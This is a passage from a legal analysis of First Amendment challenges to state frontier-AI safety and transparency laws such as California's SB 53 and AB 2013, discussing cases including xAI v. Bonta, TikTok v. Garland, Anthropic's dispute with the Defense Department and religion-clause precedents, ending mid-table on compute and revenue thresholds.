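Cyberattacks and escapes are things a model does, so reporting on them doesn't require a developer to judge anyone's speech. But help with a weapon may consist entirely of text, so a developer could argue that California is again asking about disfavored speech. The state's best answer is that SB 53 excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, so coverage depends on what a model adds to an attacker's abilities rather than on the topic. The design code had no such limit, so a widely read news story could have counted as harmful.

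Another difference is that the design code's assessments were only for the attorney general, whereas SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports are public. Publication is a greater burden on a company that would rather say nothing, but it serves the law's purpose better. Smith had noted that confidential assessments would do little to inform the public about how companies use children's data.

It is harder to tell whether SB 53 requires developers to state facts or opinions. The tests a developer ran and its model's scores are facts, but whether the remaining danger is acceptable is a judgment on which people strongly disagree. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company that thinks the danger of AI-designed pathogens is exaggerated can say so and set a high threshold, but it must still discuss the subject.

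In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of controversial content. According to a 2026 brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that supports AI transparency laws, the court thought that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but it treated the platform's opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, as a different kind of speech. A developer could argue that an SB 53 framework consists largely of opinions and reasons, because it explains how the company decides what is too dangerous.

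Finally, the design code required a plan to reduce every risk a business identified, while SB 53 requires a framework describing how the developer applies safeguards and then requires the developer to follow it. Some safeguards, such as better security for the model weights, don't affect anyone's speech. But if the developer trains the model to refuse certain questions, it is restricting text because of a risk the state told it to assess, and its duty starts to resemble the design code's, which made websites into censors. Even then, the restricted text would be the model's own answers rather than other people's posts, and courts have not settled the First Amendment status of those answers.

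The alternatives that defeated the assessment would also be less convincing here, because parental filters and public education cannot prevent someone from using a stolen model to attack a power grid.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

The first major test of disclosure duties for AI developers concerns California's AB 2013, which requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The duty took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

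Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the statute sets no level of detail for the training data summary and has no enforcement provision of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The company argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation.

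On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in Southern California, refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He classified the summary of training data as commercial speech rather than conduct because it helps people decide which AI model to use or trust. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on a certain kind of medical data.

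xAI said that California was really trying to influence what models say by exposing supposed bias in their data. Bernal found no sign of this in the statute. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from legislators.

He then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, established the lenient review that courts often give to factual and uncontroversial disclosures. *Central Hudson* (1980) established a form of intermediate scrutiny. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising.

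Even under that test, xAI had shown only a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is not enough for a preliminary injunction. The company might still prove that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could achieve transparency with a narrower law. So the ruling is a modest victory for the state, which could still lose on evidence gathered later in the case.

### The drug-price case and xAI's appeal

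Bernal relied partly on a case about drug prices, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes much of it. The Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling for PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association. Judge Lucy Koh wrote the opinion, and Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* reads the decision as reserving strict scrutiny for government reports that require a political or ideological statement.

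The drug-price ruling weakens part of the reasoning in the design code case. In 2024, Smith weighed against California the fact that companies had no clear economic reason to write the assessments. The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief quotes Koh's later explanation that this factor comes from advertising cases and poorly fits reports required by law. Few companies would volunteer bad news about their products, so if the factor counted heavily, hardly any mandatory warning would qualify as commercial speech. Smith's objections to compelled opinions and to censorship do not depend on that factor.

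PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) stresses that manufacturers must write narrative justifications for their prices. xAI (2026) argues in a supporting brief that compelled speech usually calls for strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit has expanded the category of commercial speech without a clear limit.

In its own appeal, xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It makes four main arguments against treating the summary as commercial speech, as the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief describes them:

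- The summary does not propose a transaction.
- xAI has no economic reason to publish it.
- The Oregon law required reports to an agency, whereas AB 2013 requires publication by the company itself.
- AB 2013 resembles the law on content moderation in *X Corp.*, because it asks developers how each dataset serves the "intended purpose" of the system and why they cleaned or modified the data.

The brief replies that Oregon's agency published the drug reports too, and that nobody disputes why developers clean data. It also compares the summary to a list of ingredients. xAI instead compares its training data to the formula for Coca-Cola, as Swift (2026) reports in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*. Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on the can but keeps the recipe secret, so which comparison fits depends on how much detail California requires. The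 general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted suggest it may not require much.

California told the Ninth Circuit in July 2026 that the summaries were "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) says the institute filed a brief favoring relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. xAI repeated its request for a reversal on November 18, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

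Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, by supporters of AB 2013, warns that a win for xAI would be a "roadmap" for attacking SB 53 and other state transparency laws. That is plausible, but a win for California would not protect SB 53 to the same degree. Bernal's reasoning depends on customers who are choosing a product, while a report on whether a model could help someone build a weapon mainly concerns people who may never use the model. SB 53's summaries of internal use are even further from a sale, because they can cover models the company does not sell. California would have to rely on the drug-price case or persuade a court that mild review also applies to factual reports meant for the general public.

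### From running a test to reporting the result

Suppose a state requires a developer to test whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer must then file the score, state whether it considers the risk acceptable, and reduce the risk if it does not.

The state can still argue that running the test is conduct. It loses that argument when it requires the developer to file the score, since requiring even a purely factual report compels speech. The filing requirement may still survive, because a score describes a product and isn't an opinion on a public debate. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny or something milder, and the state could explain why officials need the score.

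The required statement about acceptable risk is much more vulnerable. Like the design code, this requirement calls for an opinion on a disputed subject, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. A state could avoid much of this danger by setting the threshold itself and requiring the developer to report only whether the score exceeded it. The developer would then be reporting a fact instead of an opinion, although the state would have to defend its choice of threshold politically.

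The duty to reduce the risk doesn't require the developer to write anything, but whether it counts as conduct depends on what the developer must do. Keeping the model on a more secure server is conduct, while a requirement to change the model's answers would again raise the dispute over whether those answers are protected speech.

A state could defend the whole scheme by arguing that the report is incidental to a rule about conduct. That argument would be stronger if the law separately banned the release of any model that failed the test, because the report would then show whether the developer had obeyed the ban. SB 53 contains no such ban, and its duties to assess and reduce risk depend on the framework that each developer writes.

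This structure also affects what would survive a successful challenge. The design code's grace period and its duty to give assessments to the attorney general fell with the assessment requirement because they made no sense without it. Similarly, if a court struck down SB 53's duty to write a framework, the duty to follow one would have nothing to apply to. If the court struck down only the duty to publish, California could still require developers to write frameworks and follow them. But under the 2024 ruling, requiring a document that only the state can read still compels speech. If a law instead ordered the tests directly, in a separate section, the testing duty could stand even if a court struck down every reporting requirement.

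## Laws on conduct that fall mainly on speakers

A security duty that applies only to frontier developers may raise a First Amendment question even if it regulates only conduct. *Arcara*'s second exception covers laws that inevitably single out people engaged in expression. The exception comes from *Minneapolis Star*, which concerned a Minnesota ink tax that fell almost entirely on newspapers.

Courts have struggled to decide how disproportionately a law must burden speakers before it triggers First Amendment review. *Free Speech and Generally Applicable Laws* (Coenen, 2018) describes a five percent Seattle tax on admission fees. Several hundred businesses paid it, including about two dozen movie theaters, which accounted for 20 percent of the revenue. The Washington Supreme Court held in 1990 that the tax did not single out speakers. It distinguished an earlier case in which four businesses,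 all engaged in protected speech, had paid 90 percent of an admissions tax.

In 2015, a California appeals court took a different approach to a law that raised the penalties for traffic offenses committed to get photographs or recordings for personal gain. Paparazzi were the obvious target, but the court upheld the law because private investigators or blackmailers might break it too. Coenen finds this unconvincing, since investigators and blackmailers also gather information to communicate it.

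Whether a law that binds only frontier developers falls mainly on speakers depends on whether offering a chatbot is expression. If it is, nearly every company the law covers is a speaker, and if it is not, hardly any are. Developers also publish research and blog posts, but that cannot be enough to count them as speakers here, because banks and oil companies do the same. The state's best argument, that frontier models also write software and design proteins, resembles the California court's.

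### What the Supreme Court left open in the TikTok case

The Supreme Court most recently discussed the second exception in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In April 2024, Congress made it unlawful for other companies to help distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. The government did not dispute that a sale by then was commercially infeasible, so the law amounted to a ban on an app with more than 170 million American users. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued. The Court heard the case on January 10 and unanimously upheld the law a week later, in an unsigned opinion.

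The Court quoted *Arcara*'s two exceptions and doubted that the first applied. The law did not regulate TikTok's users, and it regulated the companies directly only by requiring a sale. Nobody had cited a case in which the Court treated a rule about who controls a corporation as a direct regulation of expression. The justices wrote, "We hesitate to break that new ground in this unique case."

They thought the challengers' argument was closer to the second exception. A ban would burden several activities that the Court had protected before, such as choosing which posts to show, and it would burden users' expression "in a non-trivial way". But the law also differed from the ones the Court had reviewed under this exception. The opinion named three differences that might affect whether the First Amendment applied:

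- The law focused on a foreign government's control of the platform.
- Congress had determined that this government was an adversary of the United States.
- Several causal steps separated the legal requirement from the lost speech. ByteDance would have to fail to sell, and other companies would then have to stop supporting the app.

The justices did not say how much weight each difference carried. They admitted that the Court "has not articulated a clear framework" for laws on nonexpressive activity that burden speakers disproportionately, and rather than provide one, they assumed that First Amendment scrutiny applied.

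Only the third difference helps a state defend a frontier safety law, since California is not trying to keep a foreign adversary from controlling OpenAI. A duty to encrypt model weights reduces speech only if the expense leads a company to delay or cancel a model, while a law that forbids a release reduces speech much more directly.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor did not join this part of the opinion. She saw no reason merely to assume that the First Amendment applied, because "our precedent leaves no doubt" that it did. TikTok expresses itself by compiling and curating videos, she wrote, and the law barred anyone from distributing that expression unless ByteDance sold the app. Even after a sale, TikTok could not cooperate with its former owner on the recommendation algorithm. In her view, the law also affected creators' right to associate with the publisher they preferred.

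Justice Sotomayor's view in *TikTok v. Garland* that the First Amendment applied fits *Arcara* better than the majority's hesitation on that question. New York's nuisance law covered any building, whereas Congress named TikTok specifically. Still, her argument depends on *Moody*'s holding that curating other people's posts is expression. A frontier developer would first have to persuade a court that training or offering a model is also expressive.

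### The review that followed

The Supreme Court assumed that scrutiny applied and chose intermediate scrutiny. The government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, an aim unrelated to what the videos said. The challengers could not escape the law by changing their speech, which supported the conclusion that the law was content-neutral.

AI duties differ in whether a developer can avoid them by changing what its model says. A developer cannot avoid a duty to guard its servers by making its model more cautious or polite. But if a law imposes extra obligations on models that give detailed answers about pathogens, the developer can escape them by changing the answers, so the law looks more like a regulation of content.

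The Court also had to explain why Congress could single out TikTok, since laws that favor some speakers over others are often a way to control content. Quoting *Minneapolis Star*, it said that a "special characteristic" of a speaker can justify different treatment. TikTok's was that it held vast amounts of personal data and was exposed to Chinese control. A state could argue that frontier developers' special characteristic is that their models can help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

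The law then survived review fairly easily. The challengers argued that China was unlikely to use TikTok for spying because it had better methods, but the Court held that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction supported by substantial evidence and did not have to choose the mildest remedy. A state would want the same latitude for its predictions about AI, but it would have a weaker claim to the extra deference that the Court gave the federal government on national security and foreign policy. The justices also warned that a law targeting any other speaker would need its own analysis.

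### The puzzle of the barred protester

*Arcara* also did not overrule an older decision that fits neither exception well. In *United States v. Albertini* (1985), the defendant and a companion had obtained secret Air Force documents and destroyed them by pouring animal blood on them. The military sent the defendant a "bar letter" forbidding him to reenter Hickam Air Force Base without permission. When he later went back to join a political demonstration, prosecutors charged him under a federal law that makes it a crime to violate a bar letter for any reason.

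The Supreme Court rejected his First Amendment defense, but only after applying the O'Brien test. Its use of the test is hard to reconcile with *Arcara*. His crime was complete when he entered the base, before the protest began, and entering a base expresses nothing. The law also applied to anyone who had received a bar letter, including someone who returned to visit a friend.

In *Arcara*, Chief Justice Burger wrote that the punished act in such cases was "intimately related" to protected expression. Coenen tests several meanings of this phrase and finds problems with each. If it covers any act that helps a person speak, it covers Justice O'Connor's newscaster, who might be speeding to the studio. If it covers only getting physical access to a place for speech, a trespasser who stands on someone's porch to denounce the owner's politics could demand First Amendment review. That reading would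 also, oddly, let a protester invoke the amendment for climbing the fence into a base but not for climbing back out.

In 2004, the Seventh Circuit struck down a curfew for minors partly because leaving home is a "necessary precursor" to speaking in public. A developer could make the same argument about training, since an untrained model cannot answer anyone. But by that reasoning, buying chips and connecting a data center to the power grid are necessary precursors too, and every electrical code would have to survive First Amendment review. A court is therefore likely to read *Albertini* narrowly. In the TikTok case, the justices quoted *Albertini* repeatedly on how to apply intermediate scrutiny, but they did not explain why *Albertini* had called for any scrutiny.

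### The size of the burden

Scholars are still looking for a principle that would explain these cases. Fallon (2025), in *First Amendment Exceptions to Otherwise Valid Laws*, calls the issues "fraught and confusing" and observes that the Supreme Court has recently excused some speakers from general laws, even though it insisted in landmark cases such as *O'Brien* that exceptions should be rare.

One answer is to look at how much speech a law prevents. In 1987 the law professor Geoffrey Stone distinguished general laws that affect speech significantly from those that affect it modestly. He has pointed to cases in which the Court protected unpopular groups, such as the NAACP in Alabama, from disclosure requirements with especially severe effects. In 1996 Michael Dorf, another law professor, proposed heightened scrutiny for any law that incidentally but substantially burdens a fundamental right,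 including speech.

This approach accounts for the loss that troubled Blackmun in *Arcara*. Dorf believed the approach was already implicit in the Court's decisions, but Coenen doubts that, because the Court allowed the closing of a bookstore in *Arcara* and the destruction of a whole inventory in *Alexander*. The TikTok case is further evidence against Dorf. If the size of the burden were decisive, a ban affecting 170 million users would easily have qualified for First Amendment scrutiny, and the Court would not have needed to assume that scrutiny applied.

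Under this theory, whether a duty in a frontier safety law survives would depend on how much speech it prevents. Extra locks on a server room would rarely prevent any, but an order that kept a finished model off the market might prevent a great deal. The theory matches most people's intuitions, but courts would find it hard to apply. Suppose a security rule costs every developer $20 million. A large company might easily pay that, while a small one might abandon its model. A court would have to decide whether the First Amendment protects only the small company, and whether users have lost anything if they can get similar answers from its competitors.

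### Suspicion of a bad motive

Elena Kagan, then a law professor, suggested a different principle in *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996). She argued that most First Amendment doctrine is an indirect way of detecting improper motives. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan* summarizes her thesis, the Court looks hardest at the laws most likely to serve such motives, for example by suppressing particular ideas. Judges can rarely prove why a legislature acted, so they rely on features of a law that make an improper motive more or less likely.

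On this view, general laws usually raise little suspicion, because legislators who pass a law such as a speed limit are probably not thinking about newspapers. Kagan doubted that reviewing such laws one by one was worth the trouble, since most would survive review. A tax that falls almost entirely on the press is more suspicious, because officials have an interest in punishing critics.

Srikanth Srinivasan's 1995 article applied similar reasoning to *Albertini*. He thought courts should review a general law when there are "special reasons to suspect a speech-restrictive motive", even if the challenger cannot prove one. The military might have prosecuted Albertini because it disliked his protest. A police officer who ticketed him for speeding on the way to the base would probably have known nothing about his plans. Srinivasan's account explains both *Albertini* and O'Connor's newscaster example,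 but the size of the burden cannot explain both. The Court has never adopted his account, but Kagan thought the justices might sometimes be acting on "a visceral sense that an illicit factor entered into a governmental decision".

Srinivasan later heard the TikTok case as chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, before it reached the Supreme Court. He voted to uphold the law under intermediate scrutiny, partly because Congress had long restricted foreign control of mass communications and partly because the law's data-security purpose was content-neutral.

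A judge suspicious of the government's motives would find some reasons for comfort and some for concern in a frontier safety law. Kagan thought courts could be less wary of regulations on commercial speech, because the government regulates commerce every day and seldom does so for ideological reasons. A rule against leaving valuable software unprotected looks like ordinary commercial regulation. But chatbots also answer questions about politicians, and their developers lobby against the laws that bind them, so officials could have a personal stake in controlling the chatbots or the developers.

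Kagan's discussion of a Cincinnati case suggests how to tell the difference. Citing safety and appearance, the city banned 62 newsracks that held commercial handbills but left in place more than 1,400 others that were just as unsightly. The poor fit between the ban and its stated reasons suggested that the city had another motive. Similarly, if a state required chatbot companies to guard their weights against theft but exempted equally dangerous models that only write code, a court should question whether the state was really concerned about theft. A law that covered both would raise less suspicion, though a developer might still object to where the state set its numerical threshold.

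Legislators often have more than one reason for a law. The government also defended the TikTok law as a way to keep China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw. The challengers called that reason content-based. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted to uphold the law, shared some of their concern, observing that what one person calls covert manipulation another calls "editorial discretion". The majority replied that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone.

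A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), calls this a loophole. It argues that any content-based reason should trigger strict scrutiny, and it quotes a 1994 opinion in which four justices said that a permissible reason does not excuse partial reliance on an impermissible one. The worry is reasonable, because a government can nearly always find a second, neutral reason. But the comment overstates the ruling by saying the Court adopted a new rule. The Court expressly declined to choose a standard for mixed motives and held only that the challengers lost under the one they had proposed. If a state senator complained about left-wing chatbots while voting for a cybersecurity bill, the state could still argue that the bill would have passed without that complaint, but the Court has not settled whether that argument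 is enough.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, two courts examined the government's motives toward Anthropic, a frontier developer, and reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military on the condition that nobody use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

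On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that defense contractors could not do business with it. The department issued formal designations under two statutes on March 3, so two courts became involved.

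In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government had argued that a contract dispute involved no speech or expressive conduct. Lin rejected this, citing *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials cannot escape the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships and calling them "nonexpressive activity".

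She then looked at why the government had acted. Hegseth's announcement condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the department's own memorandum said the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But Anthropic's restrictions had already been in place for two years, and the department had given the company a high-level security clearance during that time. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway, and Lin found that it had not done so.

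In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his explanation. He reasoned that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department had included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment.

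The timing fits either explanation, because Anthropic refused the term and criticized the department in the same public statement. The memorandum's complaints about the press are better evidence for Lin's view, since a department worried only about a contract term had little reason to mention the press. Katsas's view is more persuasive for the narrower action before his court. A buyer that cannot get a term it considers essential may well exclude the seller regardless of what the seller says in public, and Lin accepted that the department could choose another vendor. The measures she was reviewing, a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, went much further.

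The disagreement supports Srinivasan's preference for asking about the danger of a bad motive. Under his test, Hegseth's announcement would probably have been enough to make the government justify itself, and neither court would have had to decide what Hegseth's motive actually was.

These rulings would be of limited use to a developer challenging a safety statute. Officials had denounced Anthropic by name and punished it alone, whereas a statute that binds every frontier developer also burdens those that support it. *O'Brien* also makes courts reluctant to examine a legislature's motives. But if an attorney general ignored similar security lapses at several companies and sued only the one whose executives had criticized the governor, that company could claim retaliation even if the security duty itself received no First Amendment review.

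### Coenen's three tiers

Coenen tries to organize the Court's decisions rather than replace them with a single principle. He divides general laws into three tiers, depending on how they affect speech in the case at hand. Strict scrutiny applies if the state punishes speech because of its effect on an audience, as in *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the forbidden support for terrorists was teaching. Intermediate scrutiny applies if the punished act is expressive but the state would punish it whatever it communicated, as when O'Brien burned his draft card. The third tier is *Arcara*'s rule for acts that express nothing.

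His tiers apply separately to each duty in a frontier safety law. If the state fined a developer because its model's explanation of a nerve agent was too useful to readers, the fine would fall in the strictest tier, provided the explanation was protected speech. If the developer published its weights as a protest and a court found that expressive, a general ban on publishing weights would fall in the middle tier. A fine for leaving the weights on an unprotected server would fall in the *Arcara* tier.

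The difficulty with that last tier is its exceptions. Coenen lists singling out speakers, the "intimate relation" from *Albertini*, improper purpose, and a possible exception for cases that combine free speech with another constitutional right. He thinks there are now so many exceptions that the rule may not last in its present form, and he expects courts to consider more openly how much speech a law prevents. Campbell's anti-targeting principle is simpler, but it too requires a court to decide whether a law about AI models is a law about speech.

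The server fine punishes conduct that expresses nothing, and a bank that left its customer files unprotected might face a similar fine under another statute. But if the AI law binds only companies whose main product is text, a developer can argue that it singles out speakers, and the Supreme Court has declined to say how courts should decide whether a law does so. A cautious state would therefore prepare the evidence it would need under intermediate scrutiny, such as records of attempted thefts and the reasons that ordinary data-security law is not enough.

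## General applicability in religion cases and size thresholds in AI laws

The Supreme Court has said little in speech cases about how many exemptions a law can contain before it stops counting as general, but it has said much more in religion cases. Its rule for the free exercise of religion, which the First Amendment also protects, resembles *Arcara*'s but has come to allow far fewer exemptions. All three enacted AI laws exempt smaller developers from some or all duties, so a developer that has to comply would want courts to apply the religion rule in speech cases.

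### The peyote case

Alfred Smith and Galen Black were drug counselors in Oregon who took peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Their employer fired them, and the state refused them unemployment benefits. Possessing peyote was a crime in Oregon. At the time, a government usually needed a compelling reason to substantially burden religious practice.

In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled for Oregon and dropped that requirement for most laws. If a law is neutral toward religion and applies generally, believers must obey it, and the state needs only a rational basis. The National Constitution Center's *Employment Division v. Smith* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia as writing that the Court had never held that a person's religious beliefs "excuse him from compliance with an otherwise valid law". Six justices voted for Oregon, but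 only five joined Scalia's opinion, according to Oregon State University's *Religious Freedoms*. The sixth, Justice O'Connor, would have kept the older test and upheld the drug law under it.

Scalia took part of his reasoning from press cases. He wrote that a believer who thinks it sinful to support the government must still pay a general tax, just as a publisher must to stay in business. He cited a decision applying antitrust law to newspapers and contrasted it with *Grosjean*, the Louisiana newspaper tax case. The religion and speech rules therefore share some reasoning, which gives a developer some basis for arguing that they should change together.

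Congress restored the older test by statute in 1993, but the Court held four years later that the statute could not bind the states. *Smith* remains the starting point for constitutional challenges to state laws.

### How exemptions came to defeat a law

Three later cases made it harder for a law to qualify as general. The first came from Hialeah, Florida, where a Santería church that practiced animal sacrifice announced plans to open in 1987. The city council responded with ordinances against ritual killing. The council said it wanted to protect public health and prevent cruelty, but it still let people hunt, fish, exterminate pests and euthanize stray animals. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinances without dissent because the city had pursued its aims selectively, mostly against religious conduct.

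One of the Hialeah ordinances restricted where people could slaughter animals but exempted businesses that slaughtered small numbers of hogs or cattle each week. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had not explained why these businesses raised no concerns about cruelty or health. So an exemption based on size counted against the law. But the Court saw no need to say exactly how general a law must be, because the ordinances were so plainly aimed at one church.

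In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the city had stopped referring foster children to a Catholic agency because the agency would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's standard contract forbade such refusals unless a commissioner granted an exception at the commissioner's "sole discretion". The commissioner had never granted one, but the Court unanimously ruled for the agency. It held that the power to grant exceptions was enough to make the policy not generally applicable, because that power let an official decide whose reasons deserved relief.

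The Supreme Court set out the strictest version two months earlier, in an emergency order, *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021). During the COVID-19 pandemic, California limited gatherings in homes to three households. Some residents wanted to hold Bible studies and prayer meetings at home. The limit applied equally to birthday parties, so it did not single out worship. But California let customers from many households share a hair salon, shop or restaurant. Under *Tandon*, a law triggers strict scrutiny if it treats "any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise", even if it treats other secular activities as badly as religious exercise.

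To decide which activities are comparable, a court asks what risk each poses to the interest the government says it is protecting. The Network for Public Health Law's *Tandon v. Newsom* notes that people's reasons for gathering do not matter. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for three of the four dissenters, said a state need not treat "apples and watermelons" equally. She thought the obvious comparison was with secular gatherings in homes, which California had limited in the same way.

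*Smith* might have been harder to decide under *Tandon*. Oregon let people possess a controlled substance if a doctor had prescribed it, so the Court would have had to ask whether prescribed drugs posed a risk comparable to that of sacramental peyote. Oregon did not have to defend this exception in 1990, but under *Tandon* it could have argued that a doctor supervises the patient.

### The preschool case and other recent changes

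In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (June 2025), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a Maryland school district's policy without deciding whether the policy was generally applicable. The district would not let parents remove their children from lessons using storybooks with LGBTQ characters. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the burden on the parents' religious exercise was similar in character to one it had found unconstitutional in 1972, Wisconsin's requirement that Amish teenagers attend high school. Kim (2025), in *The Erosion of Smith*, argues that the decision sidesteps *Smith* and revives the older approach. The decision also moves religion law somewhat closer to Blackmun's position in *Arcara*, since he too wanted courts to look at what a law does to the protected activity.

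A pending case is directly about which kinds of exemption keep a law from being generally applicable. Colorado pays for up to 15 hours of preschool a week at participating schools, which must give families an equal opportunity to enroll regardless of characteristics including religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Catholic preschools in the Denver area refused to agree to this requirement and sued when the state excluded them. They say Colorado lets other preschools favor certain children, such as those with disabilities or from low-income families. The state replies that those preferences are consistent with its antidiscrimination rules.

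The preschools asked the justices to overrule *Smith*. On April 20, 2026, the Court agreed to hear the case but not that question, according to its notice in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026). It will decide whether a challenger must show unlimited official discretion or an exemption for identical secular conduct, or whether a weaker showing is enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026) takes the choice of questions as a sign that *Smith* is safe. *Smith* may remain in force, but if a weaker showing is enough, few laws with exemptions will count as generally applicable.

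The argument on November 3 went badly for Colorado. *More First Amendment Folly in Colorado* (Dunn, 2026) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that the state let schools give priority to children whose parents would be more involved, which tends to disadvantage single parents. He asked why the state allowed many exceptions but not a religious one. Dunn and CBS News, in *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*, both concluded that the preschools would probably win. A ruling should come by the summer of 2027. It will concern religion, so it will not directly change *Arcara*, but developers will probably quote whatever the Court says about exemptions.

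### Scalia's proposal for speech law

Scalia wanted the speech rule to match the religion rule too, but he proposed this in 1991, when *Smith* was a year old and still favored the government. The case involved two businesses in South Bend that wanted to present nude dancing. Indiana's ban on public nudity required the dancers to wear at least pasties and a G-string.

The Supreme Court upheld the law five to four in *Barnes v. Glen Theatre* (1991), but the majority did not agree on why. Chief Justice Rehnquist, with O'Connor and Kennedy, treated the dancing as marginally expressive and applied the *O'Brien* test. Justice Souter also applied that test, relying on the state's interest in preventing crimes associated with adult entertainment. Scalia alone, citing *Smith* as a model, thought the First Amendment required no scrutiny because Indiana's law regulated conduct generally and was not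 aimed at expression.

Scalia's proposal would go much further than *Arcara*. It would remove First Amendment review even for expressive conduct, as long as the state was not punishing the conduct because of what it communicated. He made an exception for spoken and written words, which he thought the government must always justify restricting. Today, a developer that published its weights as a protest could ask for the *O'Brien* test if a court found the act expressive. Under Scalia's rule, the developer would get no First Amendment review unless a court regarded the weights as words.

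Scalia argued that almost any act can express something, if only disagreement with the law that forbids it, and that judges should not have to rank the importance of the government's interests. He also said that the Court had never struck down a general law merely because someone broke it to make a point and the state's reason was too weak. This was his best evidence, because if the *O'Brien* test never changes the result, courts can drop it without affecting how cases are decided.

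But the *O'Brien* test can affect results in lower courts. The New York Court of Appeals had used it to rule for Cloud Books. The test also requires governments to give a reason unrelated to the message. Without it, a city could enforce a general ban on fires against a flag burner without ever explaining what the ban was for. Eight justices in *Barnes* were unwilling to give up that requirement. When nude dancing returned to the Court in *Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), only Justice Clarence Thomas joined Scalia's position.

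The Court has never explained at length why it did not adopt the proposal, but it has kept using or assuming intermediate scrutiny for incidental burdens on expression, including in the TikTok case. Extending *Smith* has also become less attractive to the justices most likely to favor it. Three of them voted in *Fulton* to overrule *Smith*. Justices Barrett and Kavanaugh also doubted *Smith* but did not know what should replace it. *The Radical Uncertainty of Free Exercise Principles*, a comment on *Fulton*, attributes *Smith*'s survival to that uncertainty.

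### The thresholds in the three AI laws

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major modification. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer and has more duties.

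These definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The main duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
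| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
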